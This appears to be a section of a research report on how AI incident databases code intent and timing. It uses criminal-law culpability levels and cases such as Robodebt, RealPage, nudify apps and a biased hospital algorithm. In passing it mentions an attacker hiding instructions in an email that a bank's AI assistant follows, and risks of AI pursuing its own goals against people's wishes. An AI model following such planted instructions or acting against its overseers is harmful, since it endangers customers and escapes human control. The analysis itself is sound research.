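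The definition of intent also leaves unclear whether a harm that someone foresaw but didn't want counts as intentional. Read literally, an "expected outcome from pursuing a goal" includes outcomes that nobody wanted. If the bank's sales director knows that borrowers can't repay, their debts are an expected outcome of pursuing his goal, so under this reading they are intentional, like the fraudster's thefts. Yet the longer guidance says that unintentional risks reflect "unintended consequences", which in ordinary speech could include a side effect that he foresaw and regretted.

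The repository's figures suggest that coders didn't always apply the literal reading. Developers of large models surely know that data centres use a lot of electricity and water, so if "intentional" just meant "expected", most environmental risks should probably be coded as intentional. Only 10% are, while 67% are coded as unintentional. Perhaps the writers presented the damage as an unfortunate by-product and the coders followed them. Whatever the reason, a risk coded as unintentional in this database may still have been foreseen.

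Timing is similarly ambiguous, since a flaw can enter a system long before it hurts anyone. Yampolskiy's stages classify risks by when a system acquires its dangerous properties, whereas the MIT variable uses when the risk "occurs", which could mean when the flaw appears or when the harm happens. The guidance gives vulnerabilities from coding errors as a pre-deployment risk, although a vulnerability in an unused system hasn't harmed anyone yet. Yampolskiy doesn't apply his own stages consistently, because he also lists undetected bugs under "after deployment", even though programmers must have written many of them earlier.

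This affects how to interpret the 13% pre-deployment share. Slattery and colleagues worry that too much attention to deployed systems could lead people to overlook threats from development itself. They may be right, but the figure is weak evidence for it, because some post-deployment risks are the later effects of decisions made in development. The bias is likely to be stronger for real events, which usually become news when someone gets hurt. An automated coding of 988 cases in the AI Incident Database classified 958 as post-deployment. Recording both when the flaw entered and when the harm happened would solve most of the problem. Some ambiguity would remain because developers now retrain and update models that are already in use, and a fault added in an update comes after one deployment and before the next.

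The combination "AI, intentional", which accounts for roughly 8% to 10% of the coded risks, is the hardest to interpret. The definition mentions a goal without specifying whose it is, so the label could mean that an AI system pursues its own aim or that it effectively carries out someone else's. The guidance doesn't resolve this, because one of its examples of an intentional risk is a system that people have programmed to deceive, where the intention is clearly the programmers'. The scheme's designers may not have started with the idea of a system that intends harm. When they first translated Yampolskiy's table into their variables, they marked everything in his "independently" row as unintentional.

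Most of the risks with this label seem to concern AI systems acting against people's wishes or having dangerous capabilities. It applies to 51% of the risks about AI pursuing its own goals and 67% of those about dangerous capabilities. But it also applies to 7% of the risks about inequality and worse jobs, where the goal is more likely an employer's than the AI system's. The label also doesn't establish whether an AI system can intend anything. To find out how much has been written about AI systems with aims of their own, searching the repository for that subject would work better than counting the risks marked "AI, intentional".

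## Legal mental states as a scale of intent

Criminal law distinguishes more levels of intent than AI databases do. The bank's sales director might have wanted his customers to end up in debt, expected it, ignored a warning about it or never thought about it. A database field that offers only "intentional" and "unintentional" reduces these four mental states to two.

The best-known scale comes from the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the Code recommends that legislatures replace vague words such as "maliciously" with four defined terms. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) reviews the law of 25 US states whose culpability provisions draw on the Code.

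### Four levels, and liability without any

Suppose the bank's customers pledge their cars as security for loans, and 400 of them default and lose their cars. The harm is the same in every row of this table.

| Level | Test for a harmful result | The bank's loans |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Causing the result is the person's "conscious object" | The director wants customers to default, because the bank profits from seizing and reselling their cars |
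| **Knowledge** | The person is aware that the result is "practically certain" | He wants only sales, but he has seen figures showing that hundreds of borrowers will default |
| **Recklessness** | The person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" | An analyst warns him that the assistant may be choosing people who can't repay, and he launches it without checking |
| **Negligence** | The person should be aware of such a risk but isn't | He never asks who is buying the loans, though any careful lender would |
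| **Strict liability** | None | A statute penalises lenders for unaffordable loans, whatever anyone at the bank knew |

A reckless person is aware of a risk and goes ahead anyway, while a negligent person fails to notice it. Both levels require a "gross deviation" from proper conduct, so a small lapse isn't enough for either. Proof of a higher level also satisfies the requirement for a lower one. If a statute names no level, the prosecutor must prove at least recklessness.

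The Code has a rule for people who avoid finding out. Someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes that it doesn't. If the director strongly suspects that the assistant picks customers with empty accounts and tells his analysts not to look, he counts as knowing it under the Code.

The levels apply separately to each element of an offence, such as the conduct, the circumstances and the result. In every row of the table, the director launched the assistant on purpose, and only his attitude to the defaults varies. A database that records whether an incident was intentional therefore needs to specify whether "intentional" refers to the use of the system or to the harm.

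Strict liability, which the Code calls "absolute liability", requires none of the four mental states. The Code allows it for minor offences called violations, and for offences in other statutes if lawmakers plainly meant to impose it. New Hampshire's *General Requirements of Culpability* likewise requires one of the four levels for a felony or misdemeanor, but not for a violation. A coder can't infer what anyone foresaw from liability under such a law.

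The knowledge test is hard to apply to AI systems with many users. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 conversations and has ten million conversations a month, its developer can expect about 100 dangerous answers a month. Somebody is practically certain to get one, although the risk to each user is tiny. The Code's wording doesn't settle which of these facts matters. The knowledge test also lacks the word "unjustifiable", so adding up the risk across all users could mean that the developer of almost any popular system counts as acting knowingly. A coding scheme would need its own rule for this, perhaps one that reserves "knowledge" for harm to a group that somebody had identified beforehand.

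### The foreseen side effect

The director who expects borrowers to default, but doesn't want them to, is the hardest to classify. If every borrower repaid, his plan would go better than he hoped, whereas a director who wanted to repossess the cars would be disappointed. The defaults are a side effect of the first director's plan, and legal systems disagree on whether a foreseen side effect is intentional.

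English law has moved the line between intention and recklessness several times. In *Regina v. Woollin* (1998), a father lost his temper and threw his baby son onto a hard surface, killing him. Prosecutors accepted that he didn't want to hurt the child seriously. The trial judge told the jury that it could find intent if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and the jury convicted him of murder. The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, replaced the conviction with manslaughter because "substantial risk" blurred the distinction between intention and recklessness. It endorsed an earlier test, under which a result counts as intended if the person foresaw it as virtually certain. Lawyers call this oblique intent.

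Oxford University Press' *Chapter 3 Interactive key cases* summarises a later Court of Appeal decision that treated foresight of a virtually certain death as evidence of an intention to kill, but not necessarily as the intention itself. Lord Steyn, who gave the main judgment in Woollin's case, also cautioned that "intent" need not have the same meaning throughout criminal law.

American law gives two answers. The *Model Penal Code* defines "intentionally" as "purposely", so the director who merely expects the defaults doesn't cause them intentionally. But *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) points out that in the law of civil wrongs, someone who knows that a consequence is substantially certain counts as having wanted it, so a civil court could find that the director caused the defaults intentionally. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025)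 reports a proposal by Ashton to use oblique intent to decide when an AI system's developers are criminally liable. Under that test, the director would also have caused the defaults intentionally.

Philosophers disagree about the same line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* defines the doctrine as the view that it is sometimes permissible to cause harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even if it would be wrong to cause that harm as a means to the same good. For example, an ambulance service's AI dispatcher might save lives overall by stationing vehicles in the city, although managers know that patients in outlying villages will wait longer. Those longer waits are a side effect, but if the managers had slowed the village service to frighten the government into paying for more ambulances, the waits would be their means. The doctrine could permit the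 first plan and forbid the second, even if villagers waited equally long in both cases.

The means test misses some conduct that people find objectionable. A company might try an untested medical chatbot on patients to learn where it goes wrong. The company needs the patients to take part but gains nothing from their injuries. The philosopher Warren Quinn, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought that some harms the doctrine seems to condemn are arguably unintentional for this kind of reason. Calling a harm unintentional therefore doesn't show that it is excusable.

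A yes-or-no field for intent has to count foreseen side effects as either intentional or unintentional. If "intentional" includes harm that someone foresaw as virtually certain, the ambulance managers fall into the same category as the fraudster. If it includes only harm that someone wanted, the director who had seen the figures is grouped with an engineer who overlooked a bug. Read literally, the MIT definition of intent includes foreseen harm, although its coders often seem to have counted only harm that was wanted. Adding an "unclear" option doesn't help, because the uncertainty may be about the definition rather than the facts.

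### Finding intent in a company

Most AI systems come from companies, which have no minds, so courts attribute to them the state of mind of people who work there. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) describes two ways of doing this. Under the identification doctrine, the company's state of mind is that of the senior people who direct it. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, a court can combine what different employees knew.

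The choice between the identification and collective doctrines can decide a case. Suppose an engineer at the bank knows that the assistant makes most of its sales to customers with empty accounts, a clerk knows that such customers usually default, and the director sees only the sales total. A court applying the collective doctrine would combine what all three know and find that the bank knew its loans were ruining people, while a court applying the identification doctrine would count only what the director knows. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites a 1987 judgment against the Bank of New England, in which an American appeals court approved combining employees' knowledge because companies "compartmentalize knowledge".

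Combining employees' mental states works better for establishing a company's knowledge than its purpose. If the engineer, the clerk and the director all hoped that customers would repay, combining what they knew doesn't produce a wish to seize cars. American courts can also hold a company responsible for what an employee does in the course of the job, but Mukherjee and Chang note that this still requires a culpable employee.

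AI development makes attribution harder because it often crosses company boundaries. Ayres and Balkin describe a chain in which one company trains a general model, a second adapts it and a third offers it to the public. The developer might know from tests that its model pushes hardest when a customer sounds desperate, while the bank knows which customers are desperate. Collective knowledge combines only what one company's employees know, so neither company would be treated as knowing both facts. Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, described AI research and development as "discreet, diffuse, discrete, and opaque".

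When a company has no clear state of mind, prosecutors may instead charge the person closest to the harm. Mukherjee and Chang report that after the fatal Uber crash in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The charge wasn't arbitrary, since investigators had found that she was distracted. But someone else had decided to switch off the car's emergency braking, and a criminal record of the crash would hardly show that.

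Perrier's answer is to measure what a company could have found out. He scores each method of checking a fact by its speed and reliability:

*score* = (1 − *error rate*) ÷ (1 + *time taken* ÷ *reference time*)

The company's score for that fact is the score of its best available method. Suppose a court sets a reference time of nine hours for checking whether the bank's borrowers can repay. A search by hand takes 81 hours and is wrong 10% of the time, so it scores 0.9 ÷ 10, or 0.09. An AI search with the same error rate takes one hour and scores 0.81. If the threshold for knowledge is 0.7, the bank ought to know whether its borrowers can repay only once it buys the AI search tool.

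Perrier then connects the scores to legal categories. Actual knowledge requires the company to have run a reliable check. Constructive knowledge, which the law imputes to someone who should have known, requires only that such a check was available. Deliberately avoiding an easy, reliable check could be evidence of wilful blindness. This is a sensible way to think about companies that could easily have checked, but the scores look more precise than they are. They depend heavily on the threshold and the reference time, and a court would have to choose both. The score also leaves out what the check finds, yet in one example Perrier treats a low score as showing that a medical device is unsafe.

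### Do opaque systems defeat tests of intent?

Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, argued that AI could make many tests of intent impossible to satisfy. Courts find intent in what people wrote, said and did. A computer program has no intent, but its instructions may show what its designer wanted. A system that learns from data can pursue its goal in ways that its designers neither chose nor foresaw, and perhaps can't explain afterwards. A court can then infer little about their intent from the system's behaviour. Because the law often requires proof of intent for its heaviest penalties, Bathaee worried that the worst conduct could go unpunished if a machine carried it out.

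His example of a test that still worked is the prosecution of a trader named Coscia for "spoofing", placing orders and withdrawing them once they have moved the market. Coscia's program followed fixed rules, and its programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that acted "like a decoy". If a learning system told only to maximise profit learned to spoof, there might be no such instruction to testify about.

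Bathaee distinguishes strong black boxes, which reveal nothing about their decisions, from weak ones, which experts can probe for a rough ranking of the factors that mattered. He proposes a sliding scale rather than strict liability, which he rejects because people can't take precautions against results they can't foresee. If a person makes the decision with AI's help, the ordinary tests of intent mostly still work. If the system acts autonomously, liability should depend on how transparent it was, what limits people put on it and how closely they watched it.

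Several writers think this overstates how much opacity hides. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, warns that calling AI "autonomous" and "unexplainable" can mislead people about whether existing law is adequate. The main difficulty, in Kim's view, is tracing harm through many people's conduct. Tschider, in *Humans Outside the Loop*, stresses that people make choices at every step, from selecting data to managing the finished product. Chesterman, in *AI’s “Black Box” Problem*, notes that court orders can deal with opacity caused by trade secrets and experts can deal with opacity caused by complexity, which leaves only systems that are opaque by nature.

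Another reply is that the test hasn't failed if nobody wanted or foresaw the spoofing, because a finding of "no purpose" is then correct. Under the four levels, the company may still have been reckless if it consciously disregarded the risk of releasing a system it couldn't predict into a financial market. Opacity can strengthen the evidence for recklessness even though it weakens the evidence for purpose. Bathaee's sliding scale is consistent with this, since people decide how a system is limited and monitored.

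His objection to strict liability is even weaker, because a bank that can't predict which answers will be wrong can often estimate how many will be, and can insure itself or use the assistant less.

### Objective standards for the people behind AI

Ayres and Balkin also think current AI systems lack human-like intentions, but they believe the law already has the tools it needs. The law could presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. It could also hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to an objective standard of conduct, usually reasonable care, whatever they were thinking. Ayres and Balkin argue that nobody should be able to lower a duty of care by replacing a human worker with an AI system.

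Ayres and Balkin use defamation as an example. To win a case in the United States, a public figure must show that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A language model that invents a list of crimes has no such state of mind, so they would ask instead whether its designers took reasonable care in training, filtering and testing it. Users keep their ordinary responsibilities, and someone who writes a prompt to defame a public figure would meet the higher standard whether or not the result is true.

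Ayres and Balkin argue that the law considers people's mental states to protect liberty, because people who fear punishment for honest mistakes may keep quiet or avoid useful activities. They conclude that AI programs don't need a subjective test because the programs have no liberty to protect.

Penalties for an AI's output fall on people, and a developer who fears liability for every careless output may block lawful answers too. English law once applied a similar objective standard to a human defendant. In 1960 the House of Lords treated a driver who had killed a policeman as having foreseen whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen. Critics attacked the rule, and Parliament reversed it in 1967. An objective standard seems much easier to defend when the penalty is compensation rather than prison.

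Objective standards also have practical limits. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that negligence may be hard to prove if an AI agent causes harm in a way that was difficult to predict, though it also questions whether developers who forecast benefits confidently can call harm unforeseeable. Shruti Rajagopalan observes, in an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that AI agents sometimes act with no identifiable human responsible, which may leave nobody to hold to the standard. One alternative, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), is to design the agents themselves to obey the law.

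A single standard of reasonable care would make classification less detailed. The designers of an AI system do have minds, but the standard would give the same label to a developer who overlooked a danger and one who counted on it. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) instead list factors for deciding when the law should, for a particular purpose, treat an AI system's conduct as intentional.

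### Using the scale to code incidents

Of the recent proposals, Mukherjee and Chang's comes closest to a method of grading. They treat a system's goals as evidence of what the people behind it intended, its predictions and risk logs as evidence of what they foresaw, and its safeguards as evidence of how much care they took. A system whose objective rewards getting around copyright protection would point to a specific intent to infringe. An instruction to maximise engagement "at all costs" might point to recklessness or negligence.

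They judge care by a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, which finds people at fault if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If a bank could have checked whether borrowers can repay at a cost of $40,000, and skipping the check carried a 10% chance of a $1 million loss, the expected loss was $100,000 and the bank should have checked.

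Mukherjee and Chang wrote for courts, which can order a company to hand over its logs. People who classify incidents work mostly from news reports, and the evidence they can see varies by level of intent.

A developer's purpose is sometimes clear from public evidence, as when an app is advertised as a way to undress people in photographs. If a system also has lawful uses, the person classifying the harm will usually need instructions or testimony like the programmer's in Coscia's case to establish purpose.

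Knowledge and recklessness depend on what particular people knew before the harm. The evidence is in internal figures, test results and warnings, which may emerge only after a lawsuit or an official investigation. Uber's safety driver pleaded guilty five years after the crash. A coder who assigned a level of intent in the first week after an incident would often have to change it.

Showing negligence requires a standard of care and an account of what people did, but no evidence of what they were thinking. Published research and other companies' practice can supply the standard, so an outsider may be able to argue for negligence without enough evidence to show recklessness. This creates a bias much like Hoffmann's default to "unintentional", because a company that hid its warnings well would look merely careless. In the British English-test case, the software flagged 97% of recordings, which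 should have worried any careful reviewer. Showing recklessness rather than negligence would require evidence that someone at the testing company was in fact worried, which the figure doesn't provide.

Even with these gaps, the scale would separate cases that a two-way field merges. Consider the assistant that misquoted the overdraft fee:

- The bank tested it thoroughly, and a rare error slipped through.
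- The bank never tested it.
- A tester reported wrong fees, and a manager launched it anyway.
- A manager saw from daily complaints that it was still misquoting fees, and left it running because overdrafts brought in money.

A database would probably record all of these cases as unintentional malfunctions. On the legal scale, failing to test the assistant suggests negligence, ignoring the tester suggests recklessness, and receiving daily complaints suggests knowledge. The case of the thoroughly tested assistant fits none of the levels, so a coding scheme would need separate values for "no fault found" and "not known".

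A classification based on this scale would also need a value for each party. When an attacker hides instructions in an email and a bank's AI assistant follows them, the attacker acts with purpose, while the bank may have been negligent in giving the assistant access to customers' statements.

A database may not have enough evidence to apply the legal terms. Calling someone "reckless" is an accusation, and deciding whether a risk was "unjustifiable" requires judging what the system was worth. A coder could instead record whether anyone with the power to stop the system had received a warning, when they received it, and which document shows this.

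## Harm from AI systems that work as their deployers intended

Some harm happens because an AI system does what the people running it want. The software does not malfunction, and no user defies the developer. Hoffmann's "harm by design" includes many of these cases, but it depends on the developer's purpose. A deployer can also do harm with a tool that its developer built for ordinary business, while using it as the developer expected.

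Harm can be a deployer's purpose, an accepted means to another end, or something the deployer disputes. The seller of an app that undresses women in photographs is selling the harm itself. A welfare department that demands repayments on weak evidence wants the money, and accepts that some people will suffer so that it can collect. A landlord whose software raises rents may say that he charged the market price and harmed nobody. A court can decide who is right in such a dispute, so a case may not remain in the third group.

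### Harm as the purpose

Hoffmann found dozens of incidents involving "nudify" apps in the AI Incident Database, and the victims were overwhelmingly women and girls. Image generators have existed since about 2017, but she reports that incidents surged once nudify apps became easy to find online. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, mapped 181 nudify sites. The sites together averaged more than 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, according to 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

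A user may want to humiliate a classmate while the developer wants only the subscription fee. The abuse is still not a side effect of the developer's business, because the developer would have nothing to sell without it.

The position of the app stores is less clear. TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* reports that in 2026 San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, demanded that Apple and Google remove 13 apps and accused both companies of "aiding and abetting" the sale of illegal deepfake pornography. California law makes it a crime to knowingly facilitate such images. Chiu wrote that the companies had been on notice for nearly a year, according to The Indian Express' *AI ‘nudify’ apps spark legal action against Apple, Google in US*. On the legal scale of intent, such a warning is evidence of knowledge but not of purpose. Both companies prohibit such apps.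 Google suspended the five that Chiu had identified in its store, while Apple removed three of the eight in its store and contacted the developers of four others. No court has yet tested Chiu's accusations.

AI-assisted military targeting is also meant to cause harm, but some of that harm may be lawful. Hoffmann's examples include self-guiding weapons and systems that analyse intelligence to help select targets. She notes that forces have reportedly deployed AI systems in recent conflicts involving Ukraine and Israel.

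Suppose a system recommends a building and a commander approves a strike on it. If only enemy soldiers are inside, the system worked and the killing is probably lawful. If the commander also expected the strike to kill a family next door, the system still worked, but the strike's legality depends partly on whether the expected civilian harm was excessive compared with the military advantage. If the commander had asked the system to find the homes of critical journalists, it would still have worked, and the strike would be a war crime. The system fails only if it picks the wrong building, for example by mistaking a wedding party for an enemy unit.

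A database that records "intentional harm, system worked" gives a lawful military strike and a war crime the same code. To tell them apart, the person classifying an incident needs to know who the target was and what the commander expected, but armies seldom publish either.

### Harm accepted for the sake of savings

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically raised debts against people who had received welfare payments. It raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

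The scheme relied on income averaging. Suppose a waiter earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses his job, and lives on benefits from January to June. He reports his income correctly every fortnight. The scheme takes his annual income from the tax office and spreads it evenly over 26 fortnights, so he seems to have earned A$1,000 in each one, including the 13 in which he earned nothing. It then treats some of his benefits as an overpayment that he must repay.

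Unlike Chiu's accusations, the following criticisms of Robodebt are findings of a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023. The inquiry called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). It also found that the scheme gave inaccurate results and did not comply with the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income, according to *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator.

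Robodebt raised debts automatically using fixed rules and did not use machine learning. Anton van den Hengel (2023), director of the Centre for Augmented Reasoning, objected when commentators brought it into a debate about AI in government, saying that the scheme used no AI and was "just ordinary human decision-making applied at scale". A strict count of AI incidents should leave it out, or at least mark it as borderline.

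People still use it as an example partly because governments discuss AI and older kinds of automation together. Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 5*, from a Senate inquiry into AI, notes that automated decision-making predates AI and includes systems that calculate a payment from a formula. The harm also didn't depend on the kind of software. If a learning system had guessed which people owed money, and the department had sent demands without checking, recipients would have faced much the same problem.

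Investigators also established some of what officials intended in the Robodebt case, which rarely happens in AI cases. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* covers six people referred by the Royal Commission. After reviewing thousands of documents and hearing from more than 40 witnesses, investigators concluded that one official had intentionally misled another department in 2015, while the proposal for Cabinet was being prepared. A second had intentionally misled the independent Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme in 2017. The investigators found no corrupt conduct by the other four, and they didn't refer anyone for prosecution because key admissions were inadmissible in criminal proceedings and the remaining evidence was too weak.

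Those findings concern deception and don't show that anyone wanted to bill people who owed nothing, so placing Robodebt under "accepted means" is a judgement. The argument for doing so is that the scheme sent demands first and left recipients to disprove them, which made people with little money responsible for the checking. In the Royal Commission's words, "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". The scheme also failed to deliver the expected savings. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) puts the cost to the government at about A$565 million, after those affected and their advocates had fought the scheme for years.

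### Harm that the deployer disputes

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains how two of its products, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, use confidential data from competing landlords, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. AI Revenue Management has one model that predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for an apartment, and two that predict how likely current tenants are to renew. The software uses these predictions, among other inputs, to recommend a price.

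The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and later added six property management companies as defendants. It alleged that competing landlords had unlawfully agreed to share data and to let RealPage's software align their prices, and that the software had "guardrails", rules that override the model in ways that tend to push rents above the competitive level. According to the complaint, RealPage and the landlords knew about the alignment and described it as a rising tide that raises all ships.

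If the allegations are true, higher rents were the means to higher profits, and RealPage belongs in the same category as Robodebt. The companies deny wrongdoing. A landlord could argue that every seller studies the market and that better forecasts only help him charge what tenants will pay. High rents are usually legal, but competitors can't legally agree to raise them, so the dispute is about whether landlords set their prices independently. Checking the model's predictions can't show whether they did.

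By late 2026 the litigation had produced a good deal of money and no ruling on whether the landlords colluded:

- A judge in North Carolina approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, which admitted no wrongdoing, as WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reports.
- A group of states is still suing. A court refused to throw their case out, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026). That decision lets the case continue but doesn't establish that the allegations are true.
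- Renters won approval on 15 October 2026 for settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 landlords and managers. IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* notes that their claims against RealPage and the remaining defendants continue.
- The District of Columbia was due to go to trial in March 2027, but a judge has cancelled that date, as Monterose (2026), in *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*, reports.

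The renters' settlements divide the money using estimated overcharges, which range from 2% to 13% depending on the local market. A database shouldn't record those estimates as the proven size of the harm.

Online marketplaces that rank their own goods first are a harder case still. Hoffmann names Naver, Coupang and Amazon India among those accused of doing this. A supermarket that puts its own cereal at eye level does something similar, and few people would call that harm. Competition law becomes relevant when the marketplace is so dominant that rival sellers have to use it. Whether a ranking harms anyone then depends on the company's market power and on what shoppers would otherwise have seen, and the company will dispute both.

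Two pending American cases against Amazon concern its alleged influence on prices rather than how it ranks its own goods, so we might learn little about that ranking even if Amazon loses both. In California, the question is whether Amazon used its "featured offer", the seller it displays most prominently, to stop sellers from charging less on other websites. In April 2026 a court found too many unresolved facts to give Amazon an early win, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Fails to Secure Early Victory in California Antitrust Case*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accuses Amazon of creating an artificial floor under online prices, and Koenig (2026), in *FTC Says Amazon Can't Cut Delivery From Antitrust Trial*, reports that the trial is due in 2027.

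### Why these cases are hard to code

Hoffmann often couldn't tell harm by design from misuse, and examining the app that made an image may not show which one occurred. TechSpot describes a study by researchers at Cornell and Georgetown, who found 420 face-swapping apps in the Apple and Google stores and tested 155 of them. In 70% of those tested, users could put a face on a nude image and no technical safeguard stopped them, yet none of the apps openly advertised itself for that purpose. Some developers may have disguised a nudify app as a toy, which would be harm by design. Others may have neglected to add a filter, which would make the harm misuse, but the apps would look the same to someone using them. Crush AI was easier to classify, because Facebook and Instagram carried more than 8,000 advertisements for its nudify service in two weeks.

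The uncertainty also affects the totals. According to TechSpot, the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found around 100 apps capable of nudifying, with combined revenue of about $120 million. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, puts Apple and Google's revenue from such apps at $3.9 billion, citing a later investigation by the same group. She campaigns against these apps and counts Grok, a general-purpose chatbot, among them. The two revenue figures may measure different things, but much of the gap could come from including Grok, which most customers use for other purposes.

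Deployers could clear up some of this by explaining their aims, but they have good reasons to describe them favorably. The FTC alleges that an Amazon algorithm called Project Nessie identified products whose prices other shops would raise if Amazon did, and that Amazon made more than a billion dollars from it. Amazon says that the FTC misdescribes the tool, that it was meant to stop automatic price matching from driving prices unsustainably low, and that the company stopped using it years ago. Both accounts describe software that kept some prices higher than they would otherwise have been. Whether a coder classifies it as a safeguard or a scheme to overcharge shoppers depends on whose account they accept. Even an official watchdog can't rely on what it is told, as Robodebt showed when one official intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

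Accusers also have interests. The Illinois Attorney General's announcement first presents the states' claims about RealPage as allegations, then says without qualification that apartment prices "were artificially inflated". Someone who codes incidents from press releases could easily record that as fact.

A later ruling won't always correct the record, because defendants often settle without admitting anything. Recording the status of each claim about intent (alleged, admitted, or found by a court or inquiry) and who made it would help. Robodebt's unlawfulness would then count as a finding, and the landlords' collusion would count as an allegation and might permanently remain one.

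### Why error testing misses the harm, and what catches it

Engineers test for errors by comparing what a system does with what it is supposed to do. A tester at a nudify company would report blurry or unconvincing images, and fixing them would make the app more harmful. More accurate predictions of demand wouldn't increase competition between landlords who use RealPage's software. Robodebt is a partial exception. The software would have passed a test of whether it averaged incomes correctly, but a comparison with people's actual payslips would have exposed the false debts. The department needed to check whether the scheme was lawful as well as whether the software followed its formula.

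Hoffmann recommends banning systems whose intended harm is unacceptable. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned the marketing of apps that can make realistic intimate images of people without their consent. According to 444, the law firm Taylor Wessing thinks the ban could also cover ordinary image generators that predictably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. A ban based on what an app can do has a considerable advantage over one based on its purpose, because regulators can test the app without having to prove what its developer wanted. But it may also catch developers who were only careless.

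Bans are harder to write for products with legitimate uses. New York passed a law against rent-setting software that enables price-fixing, but a federal court has temporarily blocked the state from enforcing part of it (Monterose, 2026, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*). The Justice Department's settlement leaves RealPage in business but limits how its software works. With narrow exceptions, the software can't use competitors' confidential data to recommend rents. Any such data used to train the models must be at least 12 months old and can't come from active leases. Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and any limit on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases. A monitor will check compliance for three years. Some of these terms will probably make the predictions less accurate, which is acceptable because the complaint wasn't about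 accuracy.

For military and police systems, Hoffmann recommends written conditions for relying on AI, clear responsibility for each decision, and independent bodies with the power to investigate and audit. These measures are meant to limit harm to what is necessary, since preventing all harm would defeat the systems' purpose.

People also need a way to challenge decisions about them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that anyone affected by an automated decision have a clear path to review and a plain explanation of how the process works, and that independent experts have access to the rules and algorithms. It also proposed a body to audit such systems and a requirement that new policy proposals state whether they need a change in the law. If officials had answered honestly, that last requirement might have stopped Robodebt before any letters went out.

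A right to challenge a decision only helps people who know the decision was made. Robodebt's victims at least received a demand that they could dispute. A renter has no way of knowing whether a competing landlord's confidential data helped set the rent, and a woman may never learn that a fake image of her exists. In those cases, regulators have to inspect the system without waiting for a complaint.

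## Side effects of AI systems that meet their specifications

An AI system can also meet its specification and cause harm that nobody intended, as happened with the bank's loans. This can happen because its target is a poor substitute for what people want, because the people around it change their behavior, or because several systems interact.

### A target that stands in for something else

Many American health systems run programmes that give very sick patients extra nursing and appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. Need is hard to measure, and the developer of one widely used product trained it to predict each patient's medical costs instead. This was reasonable because sicker patients usually cost more to treat and hospitals hoped the programmes would save money.

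Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the software's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital and compared them with the patients' actual costs and health. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But their health was very different. At the score where the hospital automatically picked patients for its programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

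The software didn't use race as an input. The gap arose because the software predicted spending, and Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including trouble getting to a clinic, distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. Software that predicts this spending accurately will rate a Black patient as healthier than an equally sick white patient.

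To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%. The realistic gain is smaller, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which no software could predict perfectly. The researchers also trained new models that differed only in their target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The model that predicted chronic conditions was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, which matters only if the hospital cares more about cost than need.

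Human review hardly helped. Doctors could consider patients with lower scores for the programme, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Equal reliability and unequal errors

Giving the health software a better target removed much of the problem. The dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending, is harder to resolve because the two sides disagreed about what counts as an error.

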